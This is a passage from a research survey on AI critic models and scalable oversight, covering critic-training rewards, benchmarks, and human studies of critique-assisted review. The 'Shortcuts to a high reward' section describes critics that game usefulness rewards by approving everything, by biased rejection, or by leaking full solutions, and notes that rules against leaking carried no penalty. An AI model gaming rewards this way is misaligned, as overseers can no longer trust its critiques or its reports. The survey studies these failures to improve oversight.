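The judge then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. It is instructed to give a low score if the answer improved for reasons unrelated to the critique. During training, an 8B critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the same 8B model revised the answer using each one. Training favoured the critiques with the highest TAIScores.

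The following results on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks, show how much of the improvement came from the critiques. The original answers averaged 72.33 out of 100, and the same 8B model wrote all the revisions.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Score after revision | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.30 | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | 73.34 | +1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different answer | 72.88 | +0.55 |
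| Untrained 120B critic | 73.82 | +1.49 |
| 8B critic trained to write highly rated critiques | 74.23 | +1.90 |
| 8B critic trained only on whether the answer improved | 74.44 | +2.11 |
| 8B critic trained on TAIScore | 75.11 | +2.78 |

Direct revision alone achieved about two-thirds of the improvement that followed the 120B critic's feedback, but only about a third of that which followed the TAIScore critic's. Mismatched critiques were less useful than no critique, so the benefit depended on what the critic wrote about the particular answer.

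The 8B critic had an advantage in this comparison because it had practised on writing tasks with the same reviser and the 120B critic had not. The result is therefore stronger evidence that this practice helps than that the 8B critic understood writing better.

To test how much matching matters, Kim and colleagues trained two more critics from the same starting model, each with a different reviser. They used all the critics to help train the 8B writer. The writer revised its answers using the critiques, a judge selected the revisions that improved on the originals, and the writer learned to produce answers more like those revisions. The scores below are for the writer's first attempts after this training.

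| Critic used in training the writer | Writer's score after training |
|---|---|
| TAIScore critic trained with the same 8B writer | 75.96 |
| Untrained 120B critic | 75.41 |
| TAIScore critic trained with Qwen3-4B | 75.08 |
| TAIScore critic trained with Llama-3.2-3B | 74.62 |

The matched critic did better than the 120B critic, but the two mismatched critics did worse. The small critic's advantage over the large one therefore depended on training it with the right reviser. The differences are modest. The repeated measurements came from the same trained models, so they don't show how much a second training run might change the critics' ranking.

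The writer's score rose further, to 76.72, when the writer and the critic took turns training. Human judges also preferred the writer's outputs when it had trained with the matched critic rather than the 120B critic, by 35 to 7 with 7 ties. Other work, such as *Critique-RL*, also rewards critics for successful revisions. A critic trained this way may adapt to its reviser's weaknesses.

TAIScore tries to assign credit more directly than a simple closed-loop score does, but it needs a judge that can recognise a valid critique. A second judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, agreed with the original judge on 77.9% of the pairs for which both had a preference. This is evidence that the scores are consistent, although both judges could be wrong in the same way about which critiques are good.

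### Giving revisers near-perfect feedback

Another way to isolate the reviser is to make the feedback as good as possible. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4.1 mini the right answer to each problem and, where available, a full solution. GPT-4.1 mini then wrote feedback on other models' wrong attempts, and a filter hid the final answer if the feedback revealed it. The revisers, including Claude 3.7 and several Llama models, had up to ten rounds to correct their answers.

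The researchers also estimated how well each model would do if it made full use of the feedback. All the models levelled off below that estimate. Even the best remained 15% to 25% below it on AIME 2024, a set of competition maths problems, and 3% to 8% below it on GPQA. The models did even worse at multiplication under rules borrowed from hexadecimal arithmetic, where none exceeded 20% accuracy.

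Jiang and colleagues used another model to classify the errors that Claude 3.7, with and without extended thinking, still made at the end. On the four test sets they analysed, it attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the reviser's failure to use clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to poor feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of the classifications they checked. The 100% figures include those for AIME, which has few problems, so they rest on few errors.

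The researchers describe these failures as resistance to feedback, but a reviser may have been unable to carry out the advice. In either case, a better critic would have been of limited help. Good feedback was still useful. Llama-4-Maverick scored 73.3% on AIME with detailed feedback, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

Jiang and colleagues could not explain the failures by the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions, which makes it less likely that a fixed set of impossible questions caused the failures. However, the feedback also varied between models because it responded to each model's own attempts. Making models generate 25 answers and discard those they had already tried improved the results but did not close the gap.

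Stronger revisers may appear to need less feedback only because they make fewer errors on their own. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) planted errors in good answers and compared revisions with and without simulated user feedback. One planted error changed a command for deleting inactive accounts so that it would delete every account.

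| Reviser | Errors fixed without feedback | Errors fixed with feedback | Share of the remaining gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 61% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 68% |

The smaller reviser gained 35 points from feedback and the larger one only 9, because the larger one fixed most of the errors alone and had less left to gain. Feedback closed a slightly larger share of the remaining gap for the larger reviser, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict Kim and colleagues' finding that larger revisers benefit more.

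The measure of success can also hide a critique's benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a judge model to choose between revisions made with and without feedback, in cases where only the one with feedback had fixed the planted error. The judge preferred the fixed version in 80.9% of Qwen3-8B's cases but 54.6% of Gemini-3-Flash's. A closed-loop test that relies on a judge's general preference could therefore undervalue a critique that a strong reviser needed and used.

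### A score for two models

The choice of reviser can widen or narrow the measured gap between critics. Suppose one critic correctly explains 50% of the errors and another explains 70%. If we apply the earlier formula to Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results and treat their feedback as always right, the better critic would lead by about 7 points with Qwen3-8B and by less than 2 points with Gemini-3-Flash. A reviser that almost never follows advice would also make the two critics look alike.

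In that calculation, the better critic always ranks higher because both revisers can use either critic's correct explanations equally well. The ranking can change if one critic gives advice that only a strong reviser can follow. Kim and colleagues' calligraphy example shows how this could happen, and their matching experiment shows that a critic's rank can depend on which reviser it has trained with.

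Large differences in feedback quality may persist when the reviser changes. In *CriticEval*, three sources of feedback ranked in the same order with two different revisers. But none of the experiments in this section tested a wide range of critics with a wide range of revisers, so there is little evidence about how often rankings change.

A closed-loop score therefore measures the critic and the reviser together, even when one model does both jobs. In RealCritic, the reviser changes whenever the critic does, so o1-mini's lead could come from better critiques, better revising or both. Testing all the critics with the same few revisers, and subtracting the score each reviser gets by direct revision, would make the comparison much fairer. If the critics then ranked differently with different revisers, the most relevant ranking would be the one from the reviser most like the person or model that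 will use the critiques.

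## Training critics on the usefulness of their critiques

Training a critic on closed-loop scores is a harder test of those scores than using them to rank existing models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces many outputs, gets a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those that received the highest rewards. If good corrections were a reliable sign of good critiques, a critic rewarded for leading another model to good corrections should get better at everything an overseer has to do. But training may not improve a skill that the score fails to measure, such as telling right answers from wrong ones.

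### Three ways to reward a useful critique

*Critique-RL* compares three rewards that depend only on the answers before and after correction. Only the critic is trained, and the reviser stays fixed. Let r(y) be 1 if the original answer y is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let y′ be the corrected answer.

- The *correctness reward* is r(y′).
- The *change reward* is r(y′) − r(y).
- The *repair bonus* is 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right, and 0 otherwise.

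| Answer before and after | Correctness reward | Change reward | Repair bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, then right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right, then right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The researchers tried each reward on GSM8K with critics based on Qwen2.5-3B. The correctness and change rewards made the critic too cautious, so it turned fewer right answers into wrong ones, but its fix rate hardly improved. The repair bonus made it too eager, so it fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling right ones. Under every reward, the critic's verdicts got better on either right answers or wrong answers and worse on the other.

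It makes sense that the correctness and change rewards had similar effects. For any given answer they differ by a constant that the critic cannot influence, so they favour the same critiques.

The over-eagerness follows from the size of the repair bonus. Suppose a critic sees 100 answers that each have an 80% chance of being right. If it objects to all of them, the reviser repairs 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 20% of the right ones, for 8 repairs and 16 new errors. Under the correctness reward, the critic scores 8 points lower than if it had approved everything. Under the repair bonus, it gains 8 points and loses only 3.2, so objecting raises its reward even though it makes the answers worse.

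The correctness reward is the same for repairing a wrong answer as for preserving a right one, so it doesn't explain the critic's caution. About two-thirds of the reviser's answers were right before any critique, which made approval a safe choice, while a repair required the critic to find the error and the reviser to act on the advice. The researchers' explanation, which could also be true, is that all three rewards depend on the reviser's answer and don't measure the critic's judgement.

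These findings come from training curves for one small model on one dataset, but the main experiments support them. The researchers also trained critics on three sets of maths problems with Retroformer and CTRL, two earlier methods that reward only usefulness. These critics' average verdict accuracy differed from that of critics trained only on example critiques by −1.2 to +3.6 percentage points, depending on the method and model size. *Critique-RL*'s own method raised accuracy by about 12 points at both sizes.

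### Rewarding the verdict first

That method has two stages. In the first, the critic gets a reward of 1 if its verdict v on the original answer is correct and 0 if not, whatever the reviser does next. In the second, the reward is

r(y′) + β × 1[v = r(y)]

where 1[v = r(y)] is 1 for a correct verdict and β sets how much the verdict counts. In both stages a penalty discourages the critic from drifting too far from the model that began the stage. The researchers give β as 0.2 in the main text and 0.9 in an appendix, so it is unclear how heavily the verdict counted in the second stage.

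The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B on the test questions from the three datasets used in training. AQuA contains multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Critic | MATH, right after revision | GSM8K, right after revision | AQuA, right after revision | Average verdict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempts) | 45.7% | 75.7% | 63.4% | – |
| Trained on example critiques | 51.8% | 78.8% | 59.5% | 71.9% |
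| Trained for usefulness only (CTRL) | 53.9% | 81.4% | 65.0% | 75.5% |
| Two-stage training | 58.4% | 87.7% | 65.8% | 84.6% |

The paper's headline gains, 9.02 percentage points on these tasks and 5.70 on two unfamiliar datasets, are measured against first attempts with no critic. Compared with the CTRL critic, the gains are 3.9 and 2.5 points. These smaller gains better indicate the value of the two-stage reward, because the reviser had a second attempt with either critic. The researchers did not test direct revision by the same reviser.

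An experiment with a different reviser shows why that control matters. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, got 21.6% of the questions right on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems. The CTRL critic's verdicts on these answers were correct only 21.3% of the time, about the same as if it had approved every answer. Yet after revision, 29.0% of the answers were right. The two-stage critic's verdicts were correct 51.1% of the time, but revision with its critiques raised accuracy only slightly more, to 30.4%. Much of the improvement probably came from the reviser's second attempt. The two critics would have received almost the same closed-loop score, although one was far better at judging the answers.

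The researchers also tested the 3B critic with parts of its training removed. Rewarding only the verdict raised verdict accuracy on MATH from 66.5% to 78.7%, but the share of right answers after revision rose only from 44.2% to 45.9%. Adding the second stage, with its usefulness reward, raised this share to 48.6%. The usefulness reward therefore improved revisions beyond what training on verdicts alone achieved.

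The critic became worse at judging answers when the researchers dropped the verdict reward and the drift penalty from the second stage. On AQuA, its verdict accuracy fell from 68.2% after the first stage to 61.6%, about where it had been before reinforcement learning. On MATH, verdict accuracy fell by one point, but the critic became more useful, with corrections improving by 1.4 points.

There is also some evidence that the finished critic's successful critiques were usually good. The researchers took 600 critiques that had led to a wrong answer being fixed and had GPT-4o grade them with access to the correct answers and solutions. It rated 93.3% as high-quality and found that 96.2% had the correct verdict. The critic was trained on verdicts as well as usefulness, so these figures may not hold for one trained on usefulness alone. They also do not cover the critiques that failed.

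### Usefulness alone, on code

*Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning), which was designed for programming, where tests take the place of an answer key. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes every test and 0 otherwise.

The critic and the reviser both started as Qwen2.5-Coder, a 32-billion-parameter model for programming, and the researchers trained only the critic. They first ran each program and had the critic write critiques with the help of hints, such as a failed test case. They then trained it to write the same critiques without the hints. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning on 18,820 competition problems.

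For each program the critic wrote eight critiques, and training compared them with one another:

A = (R − μ) / σ

R is the reward for one critique, μ is the average of the eight rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Training makes critiques with a positive A more likely. If all eight revisions pass, or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program. It therefore gets little credit for programs the reviser would have repaired anyway, which partly serves the purpose of a direct-revision control.

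The published percentages for CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, are consistent with five attempts at each of 165 problems. If so, 65 of the 825 original programs were right and 760 were wrong, and the results convert to the counts below. The verdict score is the average of the F1 scores for passing and failing programs.

| Critic | Wrong programs fixed (of 760) | Right programs spoiled (of 65) | Right after revision | Verdict score |
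|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 19 | 15 | 8.4% | 61.2 |
| Trained on example critiques | 29 | 25 | 8.4% | 68.6 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 17 | 10.7% | – |
| CTRL | 39 | 7 | 11.8% | 69.1 |

Reinforcement learning made the critic much more useful but improved its verdict score by only about half a point. This agrees with *Critique-RL*'s finding that rewarding usefulness does little to improve how well a critic judges answers. The CTRL critic fixed about as many programs as GPT-4o did, and its advantage came from breaking fewer correct ones.

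The results fit less well with the claim that this reward makes critics over-cautious. Most of the improvement came from doing less damage, but the critic also fixed 39 programs, compared with 29 before reinforcement learning. Its critiques led to larger changes to the code than the untrained model's. The starting point may explain the difference from GSM8K, where most answers were right before any critique and approval was usually rewarded. On problems as hard as these, approving everything would get almost no reward.

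The CTRL critic helped less consistently with a different reviser. When GPT-4o wrote and revised the programs, the critic raised the success rate on CodeContests from 20.6% to 23.0%, while GPT-4o's own critiques raised it to 21.0%. On LiveCodeBench, which has more recent problems, GPT-4o reached 33.4% with the CTRL critic, 34.8% with its own critiques and 35.4% with critiques from the untrained Qwen2.5-Coder.

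Programs revised on the critic's advice also ran out of time more often. With Qwen2.5-Coder as the reviser, 16.6% of the revised programs on LiveCodeBench timed out, compared with 10.5% of the originals. In one published example, the critic advised replacing a fast but faulty method with nested loops that check every possible substring. Such advice can produce a correct program that is too slow for large inputs.

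### Rewarding the verdict and the correction together

In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) first trained critics on about 10,000 critiques that a larger model had written and that had correct verdicts. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, this raised the verdict accuracy of a critic based on Qwen2.5-14B from 51.8% to 80.6%, but the reviser using its critiques solved only 15.0% of the problems instead of 14.5%. For a critic based on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, verdict accuracy rose from 71.5% to 78.9% while accuracy after revision fell slightly.

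The researchers found that the critics often reached the right verdict through superficial or faulty reasoning and gave vague advice. The rise in verdict accuracy may also be less impressive than it looks, because the Qwen model got only 14.4% of these problems right. If the test used a typical sample of its answers, a critic that rejected every answer would have scored about 86%.

Their solution was to reward both the verdict and the correction:

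reward = J + λS

J is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise. S is the share of eight corrections that are right, but it counts only if the original answer was wrong and the critic said so. The weight λ sets how much S adds to the reward. A critic that approves a wrong answer gets no reward, even if the reviser fixes it. Under *Critique-RL*'s second-stage reward, the same critic would earn credit for the fix.

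The researchers drew about 120,000 maths problems from a public collection and kept at most one right and one wrong answer to each. They trained the critics for 600 steps on the verdict alone, because generating corrections takes a lot of compute, and then for 300 steps with both rewards. For the critic based on Qwen2.5-14B, they also trained a version on the verdict alone for the last 300 steps. The table shows the share of right answers after one round of correction.

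| Training of the Qwen2.5-14B critic | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example critiques only | 15.0% | 15.2% | 46.6% |
| Then verdict reward throughout | 19.6% | 21.7% | 53.6% |
| Then verdict reward, followed by both rewards | 21.2% | 23.0% | 55.7% |

The verdict reward alone improved the results by 4.6 to 7.0 points, and adding the usefulness reward improved them by another 1.3 to 2.1. Most of the gain in usefulness therefore came from the verdict reward. This is partly because the reviser in the test rewrote only the answers that the critic rejected, so better verdicts left more right answers unchanged and gave more wrong ones a second attempt, regardless of the critique's content.

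For the critic based on the reasoning model, the last 300 steps changed the results by +1.2, −0.7 and −0.1 points. The researchers did not run the verdict-only comparison for this critic, but there is no sign that the usefulness reward helped consistently. A reasoning model may already give good enough advice once it has identified an answer as wrong.

These results support *Critique-RL*'s conclusion that critics need a separate reward for their verdicts, but they do not test its account of what happens without one, because every version of RefCritic received that reward. The two papers differ mainly on how much good verdicts help. In *Critique-RL* a large improvement in verdicts produced a small improvement in corrections, while in RefCritic verdict training produced most of the gain. One possible reason is that RefCritic's reviser never saw critiques of answers the critic had accepted,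 so it could not make those answers worse.

RefCritic also got better at locating errors, although nobody had labelled the wrong steps in its training data. On ProcessBench, Qwen2.5-14B's average score rose from 49.7 to 68.0 and the reasoning model's from 68.8 to 77.1. This is encouraging for oversight, since the critic improved at something it was not directly rewarded for. But the researchers report no ProcessBench score for verdict-only training, so the improvement may not have come from the usefulness reward.

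### Keeping only the critiques that work

Usefulness can also serve as a filter on training examples. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), the team that built RealCritic, used it this way in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*. In their method, SCRIT (Self-evolving CRITic), Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote critiques of other models' solutions to maths problems and was then trained on the critiques that passed a check.

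When the model critiqued solutions without help, it often approved wrong steps, which the researchers call "rubber-stamping". They therefore gave it a correct solution to the same problem to study before it critiqued the other solution and wrote a correction. The same model then reviewed the correction and accepted it only if it found no errors. This check measured whether the model accepted the correction, because it did not compare the correction with the known answer. About 51% of the 665,000 critiques passed, and the researchers then trained the model on 170,000 of them without showing it the correct solutions.

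The pass rate for critiques was 91.8% on GSM8K but only 27.1% on Olympiad problems, the hardest ones, so the critic got less training on the kind of work people most need help with.

The researchers tested the critic on RealCritic's problems and reported a 10.0% relative gain in accuracy, with the average rising by 5.3 points.

| Answers under review | Before SCRIT | After SCRIT |
|---|---|---|
| All wrong | 39.7% | 50.0% |
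| Half right, half wrong | 57.7% | 62.1% |
| The untrained model's own answers | 61.7% | 62.9% |

The critic improved on all eight test sets when every answer was wrong. MMLU-STEM accounted for nearly two-thirds of the gain on the mixed answers and about four-fifths of the gain on the model's own answers. The classical models' scores on that set had been suspiciously low in self-critique.

If the fix rate was the same in the mixed set as in the all-wrong set, the damage rate was about 24% before training and 26% afterwards. SCRIT therefore seems to have taught the critic to fix more errors without teaching it to leave right answers alone. In contrast, CTRL's reinforcement learning mainly reduced the damage.

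SCRIT's critic also got better at finding the first error in a solution, with its average score rising 19%, from 37.8 to 45.0. The researchers used their own version of the test, which accepted a step next to the labelled one but also required a right correction, so the scores are not comparable with RefCritic's.

The check contributed little to the corrections. In a smaller experiment with 10,000 training examples, removing it lowered average accuracy after correction by 0.8 points and the error-finding score by 3.0. Showing the model a correct solution while it wrote the training critiques mattered more. With the full training data, accuracy after correction was 58.3% with this help and 55.1% without it, and the error-finding score was 45.1 with it and 38.7 without it.

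Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) combined a filter with an open-loop reward in *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*. They first trained reasoning models on those of the models' own critiques that agreed with the answer key. Then a judge such as GPT-4o scored the models' reflections from 0 to 10 for qualities such as truthfulness, specificity and whether they proposed a valid correction. The average accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% after the first stage and 65.1% after the second. These scores are for the model's own answers, so they are not direct evidence that it could oversee another model. They do suggest that rewarding a critique's content can help without testing what a reviser does with it, provided the judge is reliable.

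### Shortcuts to a high reward

A critic can sometimes earn a high reward without criticising well, most easily by telling the reviser to change nothing. If two-thirds of the original answers are right and the reviser follows this advice, a critic that approves every answer averages about 0.67 under the correctness reward. It averages zero under the change reward, but only because that reward subtracts the same 0.67 from every critic's average.

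A separate verdict reward reduces the incentive to approve every answer, but it can still favor rejection. RefCritic's training data contained roughly equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so approving everything would have earned an average reward of about 0.5. Rejecting everything would have earned the same 0.5 plus a bonus for each successful repair, or 0.6 in total if a fifth of the wrong answers were repaired and λ was 1. An accurate critic would still earn much more than either strategy, but an unsure critic would do better on average by rejecting. Measuring the fix and damage rates separately, as *Critique-RL* and CTRL did, would reveal a bias in either direction.

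SCRIT's method allows a subtler shortcut. A model that has seen a correct solution can approve every step of another solution, then reject its final answer because the two answers differ. The verdict is correct, but the critique doesn't identify where the reasoning went wrong. The researchers found critiques like this in their data, and their check was meant to remove them. The check had a larger effect on error-finding than on corrections, which suggests that it removed at least some of them.

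The hardest shortcut to detect is for the critic to solve the problem and put the whole answer in its critique. The reviser then only has to copy it, and a usefulness reward scores this as highly as a careful explanation. The shortcut earns the most reward when the critic can solve problems that the reviser cannot. In most of these experiments the critic and reviser began as the same model, which limits this advantage at first, but the critic may become better than the reviser at solving problems as it trains.

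Xie and colleagues told their critic not to provide direct solutions. Tang, Xiang and colleagues told theirs not to reveal any answer, and also removed example critiques that seemed likely to reveal the solution. The rewards include no penalty for breaking these rules, so a critic could learn to ignore them without losing reward. Neither team reports how often the trained critics' comments contained the answer, and *Critique-RL* does not describe a safeguard against revealing it. Kim and colleagues' four-part reward is stricter, because a judge also rates the critique itself.

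CTRL's examples suggest that its critic did not simply hand over solutions. In one, it recommended a data structure for tracking which numbers had to be equal and left the reviser to write the code. A few examples cannot show how common this was. RefCritic's critiques grew from about 500 tokens to 3,500 during training, which gave the critic much more room to solve the problem itself, though in the method's formal description the reviser receives only the closing suggestions.

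SCRIT has no safeguard against the critic giving away the answer, because the critic writes the correction itself. Some of its improvement on RealCritic could therefore come from better problem-solving. An engineer relying on a critic trained this way might get a working replacement for the program she was reviewing without an explanation of what was wrong with the original.

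## People and weaker models overseeing stronger ones

A critique can lead a model to a good correction and still leave a human reader unsure whether to trust the answer. A more direct test of oversight gives critiques to a supervisor who knows less than the system being overseen and measures whether the supervisor's judgements improve. OpenAI ran two early experiments of roughly this kind with human reviewers. Later researchers have tried harder questions, studied a critic in everyday use, and had small models critique larger ones.

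### Finding more flaws with a critic's help

In a 2022 experiment, Saunders and colleagues asked people to list every flaw they could find in a short summary. Half worked alone, and the other half saw eight critiques written by a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. The same model wrote some of the summaries, and people wrote others, sometimes deliberately hiding a flaw.

People who saw the critiques listed about 50% more flaws. They found the planted flaw in misleading summaries 45% of the time, compared with 27% without critiques. They could have listed more flaws by accepting bad critiques, so the researchers asked the people who wrote the misleading summaries to check the lists. These writers considered 71% of the flaws valid on lists made with critiques and 73% on those made without them, so the extra flaws were about as likely to be valid as the others.

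Assisted readers also gave the model's summaries lower ratings, averaging 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Nobody knew the right ratings, so this doesn't show that the lower ones were more accurate. The task was also fairly easy: it took people up to about ten minutes, and they were told to read only as much of the text as they needed. The critiques may have helped mainly by directing attention to things that people could have found with more care. An overseer of a very capable model would also need help finding things that care alone would not reveal.

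### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

A critic can only help a person with the flaws it mentions. To measure how much a model notices about an answer but leaves out of its critique, Saunders and colleagues had each model write two answers to a question and compared two ways of choosing between them. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each answer contained a flaw. In the second, the model critiqued each answer, a person judged how serious the flaw was, and the answer with the less serious flaw won.

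If the first method picks better answers, the model can apparently detect flaws that it fails to explain. The difference in quality is the *discrimination-critique gap*:

gap = quality of answers chosen by the model's estimate − quality of answers chosen by its critiques

The gap on summaries was positive and stayed about the same across five models of increasing capability, because the larger models got better both at writing helpful critiques and at detecting flaws. On tasks where a program could check the critiques, the gap was positive for logic puzzles and negative for addition and reading comprehension, with no consistent trend.

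Neither method measures only what it is meant to measure. As Saunders and colleagues point out, a model might recognise a careless author's writing style and lower its estimate without having found a flaw. The critiques also had an advantage, because the model could guess and a person would discard the invalid ones. The models are also very old, from before developers trained critics with reinforcement learning. But newer critics can show a similar gap between judging an answer and explaining its flaws. Early in RefCritic's training, its verdicts improved greatly while its advice stayed vague.

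### Bugs found and bugs invented

OpenAI's second experiment used computer code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to review programs written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the programs and described each one, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The same contractors then compared and rated several critiques of each program they had altered, and these ratings supplied most of the training signal.

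The human reviewers in the experiment had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each program. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. For bugs that ChatGPT had made on its own, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's critique to the human one in 63% of cases.

Both models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The critics that invented more bugs tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug. McAleese and colleagues could adjust the balance between catching real bugs and inventing false ones by changing the length of the critiques, but they did not know which balance would help reviewers most.

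Contractors also edited comments that CriticGPT had drafted. These teams wrote more thorough critiques than contractors working alone, though no more thorough than CriticGPT's, and they invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT did alone. The contractors often deleted comments but less often added any, so they helped mainly by removing false alarms. This improves oversight, but it doesn't help with bugs that the critic misses.

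CriticGPT also reviewed answers in ChatGPT's training data, mostly not involving code, that a human rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave such low ratings to only 6% of supposedly flawless answers. The comparison combines two effects, since the critic both selected which answers to re-examine and directed raters to possible faults. Either would be useful to an overseer, provided the critiques did not lead people to see faults that were not there.

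The researchers rated the critiques that people wrote. They did not measure whether people with a critic accepted more correct programs and rejected more faulty ones. The programs were short, and none had bugs spread across several files.

### When people have to decide

Later human studies measured decisions, and their results are less encouraging. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. The participants answered alone, questioned a language model, and then answered again. They knew that the model was usually but not always right, and it was right on exactly three of the four questions.

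Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%. But they would have scored 75% by accepting whatever the model said, so overseeing it made the result slightly worse. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, which did not significantly improve their accuracy overall but did seem to help when the model was wrong.

In 72 conversations, the participant reached the right answer even though the model's own answer was wrong. In 40 of these, the participant got the model to contradict itself, worked out the right answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. An overseer with little expertise can use this kind of questioning, but it would fail against a model that is consistently wrong or that hides its mistakes well.

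The second experiment came closer to testing critiques. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Half of them also received a list of points worth checking, which GPT-4 had written. For a Lojban translation, for example, GPT-4 suggested looking up the two verbs that distinguished the options. For every question GPT-4 got wrong, experts had judged that at least one point on the list was likely to help.

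People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did slightly worse than GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time. After doing their research, people were also more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the cause was confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

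An influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues had more encouraging results. Its participants did better with a model's help than either they or the model did alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered the questions they knew and trusted the model on the rest. That strategy works as long as people know things that the model doesn't, which becomes less common as models improve.

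The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check facts in sentences written by Gemini. A second model, the fact-checker, searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences, while a majority vote among people was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the fact-checker 60.5%. Leaving just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

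The researchers then showed people different parts of the fact-checker's output for the 280 sentences. Individual raters were right 69.3% of the time without help and 73.3% with the search results and quoted evidence. When they also saw the reasoning and verdict, they were much more accurate if the fact-checker was right but less accurate than unaided raters if it was wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. A critique consists largely of reasoning and a verdict, so this result is discouraging for critics that are often wrong.

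With the evidence, people and the fact-checker together reached 91.3% accuracy. But Jain and colleagues compared this with ratings from the start of the study, when the raters had less practice, so practice may explain some of the gain. In a later round, the combination reached 90.3% without assistance. By then the evidence no longer helped, and showing people everything, including the fact-checker's confidence, made them less accurate.

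*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports better results. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, Qwen2.5-7B's answers were right 46.1% of the time, and people answering alone did worse. After critiquing the model's answers, people were right 53.1% of the time. The model's own critiques were right only about 47.7% of the time, but people who critiqued those critiques were right 56.3% of the time. The percentages fit a test of 128 items, on which the rise from 46.1% to 53.1% would be nine items.

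The studies' results may differ because of their subject matter. People can often find the error in a solution to a maths problem they could not solve themselves, but they have little to check a Lojban translation against if they don't know the language. If subject matter does explain the difference, critiques will help least where the overseer has the least independent knowledge. This is a guess, because the studies also differed in many other ways.

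### A critic in everyday use

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a code critic that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex programming models. Unlike CriticGPT, it can search the whole codebase and run code. It reviews every change proposed within OpenAI but comments on only some of them. By October 2025, it was also reviewing more than 100,000 changes a day from outside the company.

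The team deliberately trained the reviewer to miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, since engineers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments with the highest expected value:

value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves an hour, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 5. A comment is worth making if it has at least a 23% chance of being correct. If checking takes an hour, the comment is never worth making, however likely it is to be correct. Checking can take that long. In a talk, also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, one of the developers recalled several comments on old code that looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed they were right. A closed-loop benchmark does not count this time, because the reviser never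 has to decide whether checking a comment is worth an hour.

When the reviewer comments, authors change their code in 52.7% of cases, which suggests that they find many of the comments worth acting on. This rate is a kind of closed-loop score. In one way it is better than RealCritic's, because the work is real and someone with a stake in the outcome decides whether to act.

But the figure does not measure how many comments were correct. Authors may follow bad advice from a reviewer they trust, or ignore good advice when they are rushed. It also omits the bugs that the reviewer missed, so a reviewer that commented only on obvious mistakes might score very well. Codex often helps to make the change, so the same model may both raise the objection and deal with it.

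A fall in the number of bugs that reach users would be more informative evidence. Trębacz and colleagues say that fewer changes now need later bug fixes, but they give no numbers and don't say what else changed in that period. They also warn that teams may come to treat a review without comments as a guarantee of safety.

### Weak critics and strong revisers

People might oversee a strong model more effectively through a weaker model they trust. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li et al., 2026) argues that the weaker model should act as a critic rather than a judge. A critic can help by pointing out a missing condition or a special case that needs checking, even if it could not solve the problem or recognise the right answer. The strong model then uses its own knowledge to act on the advice.

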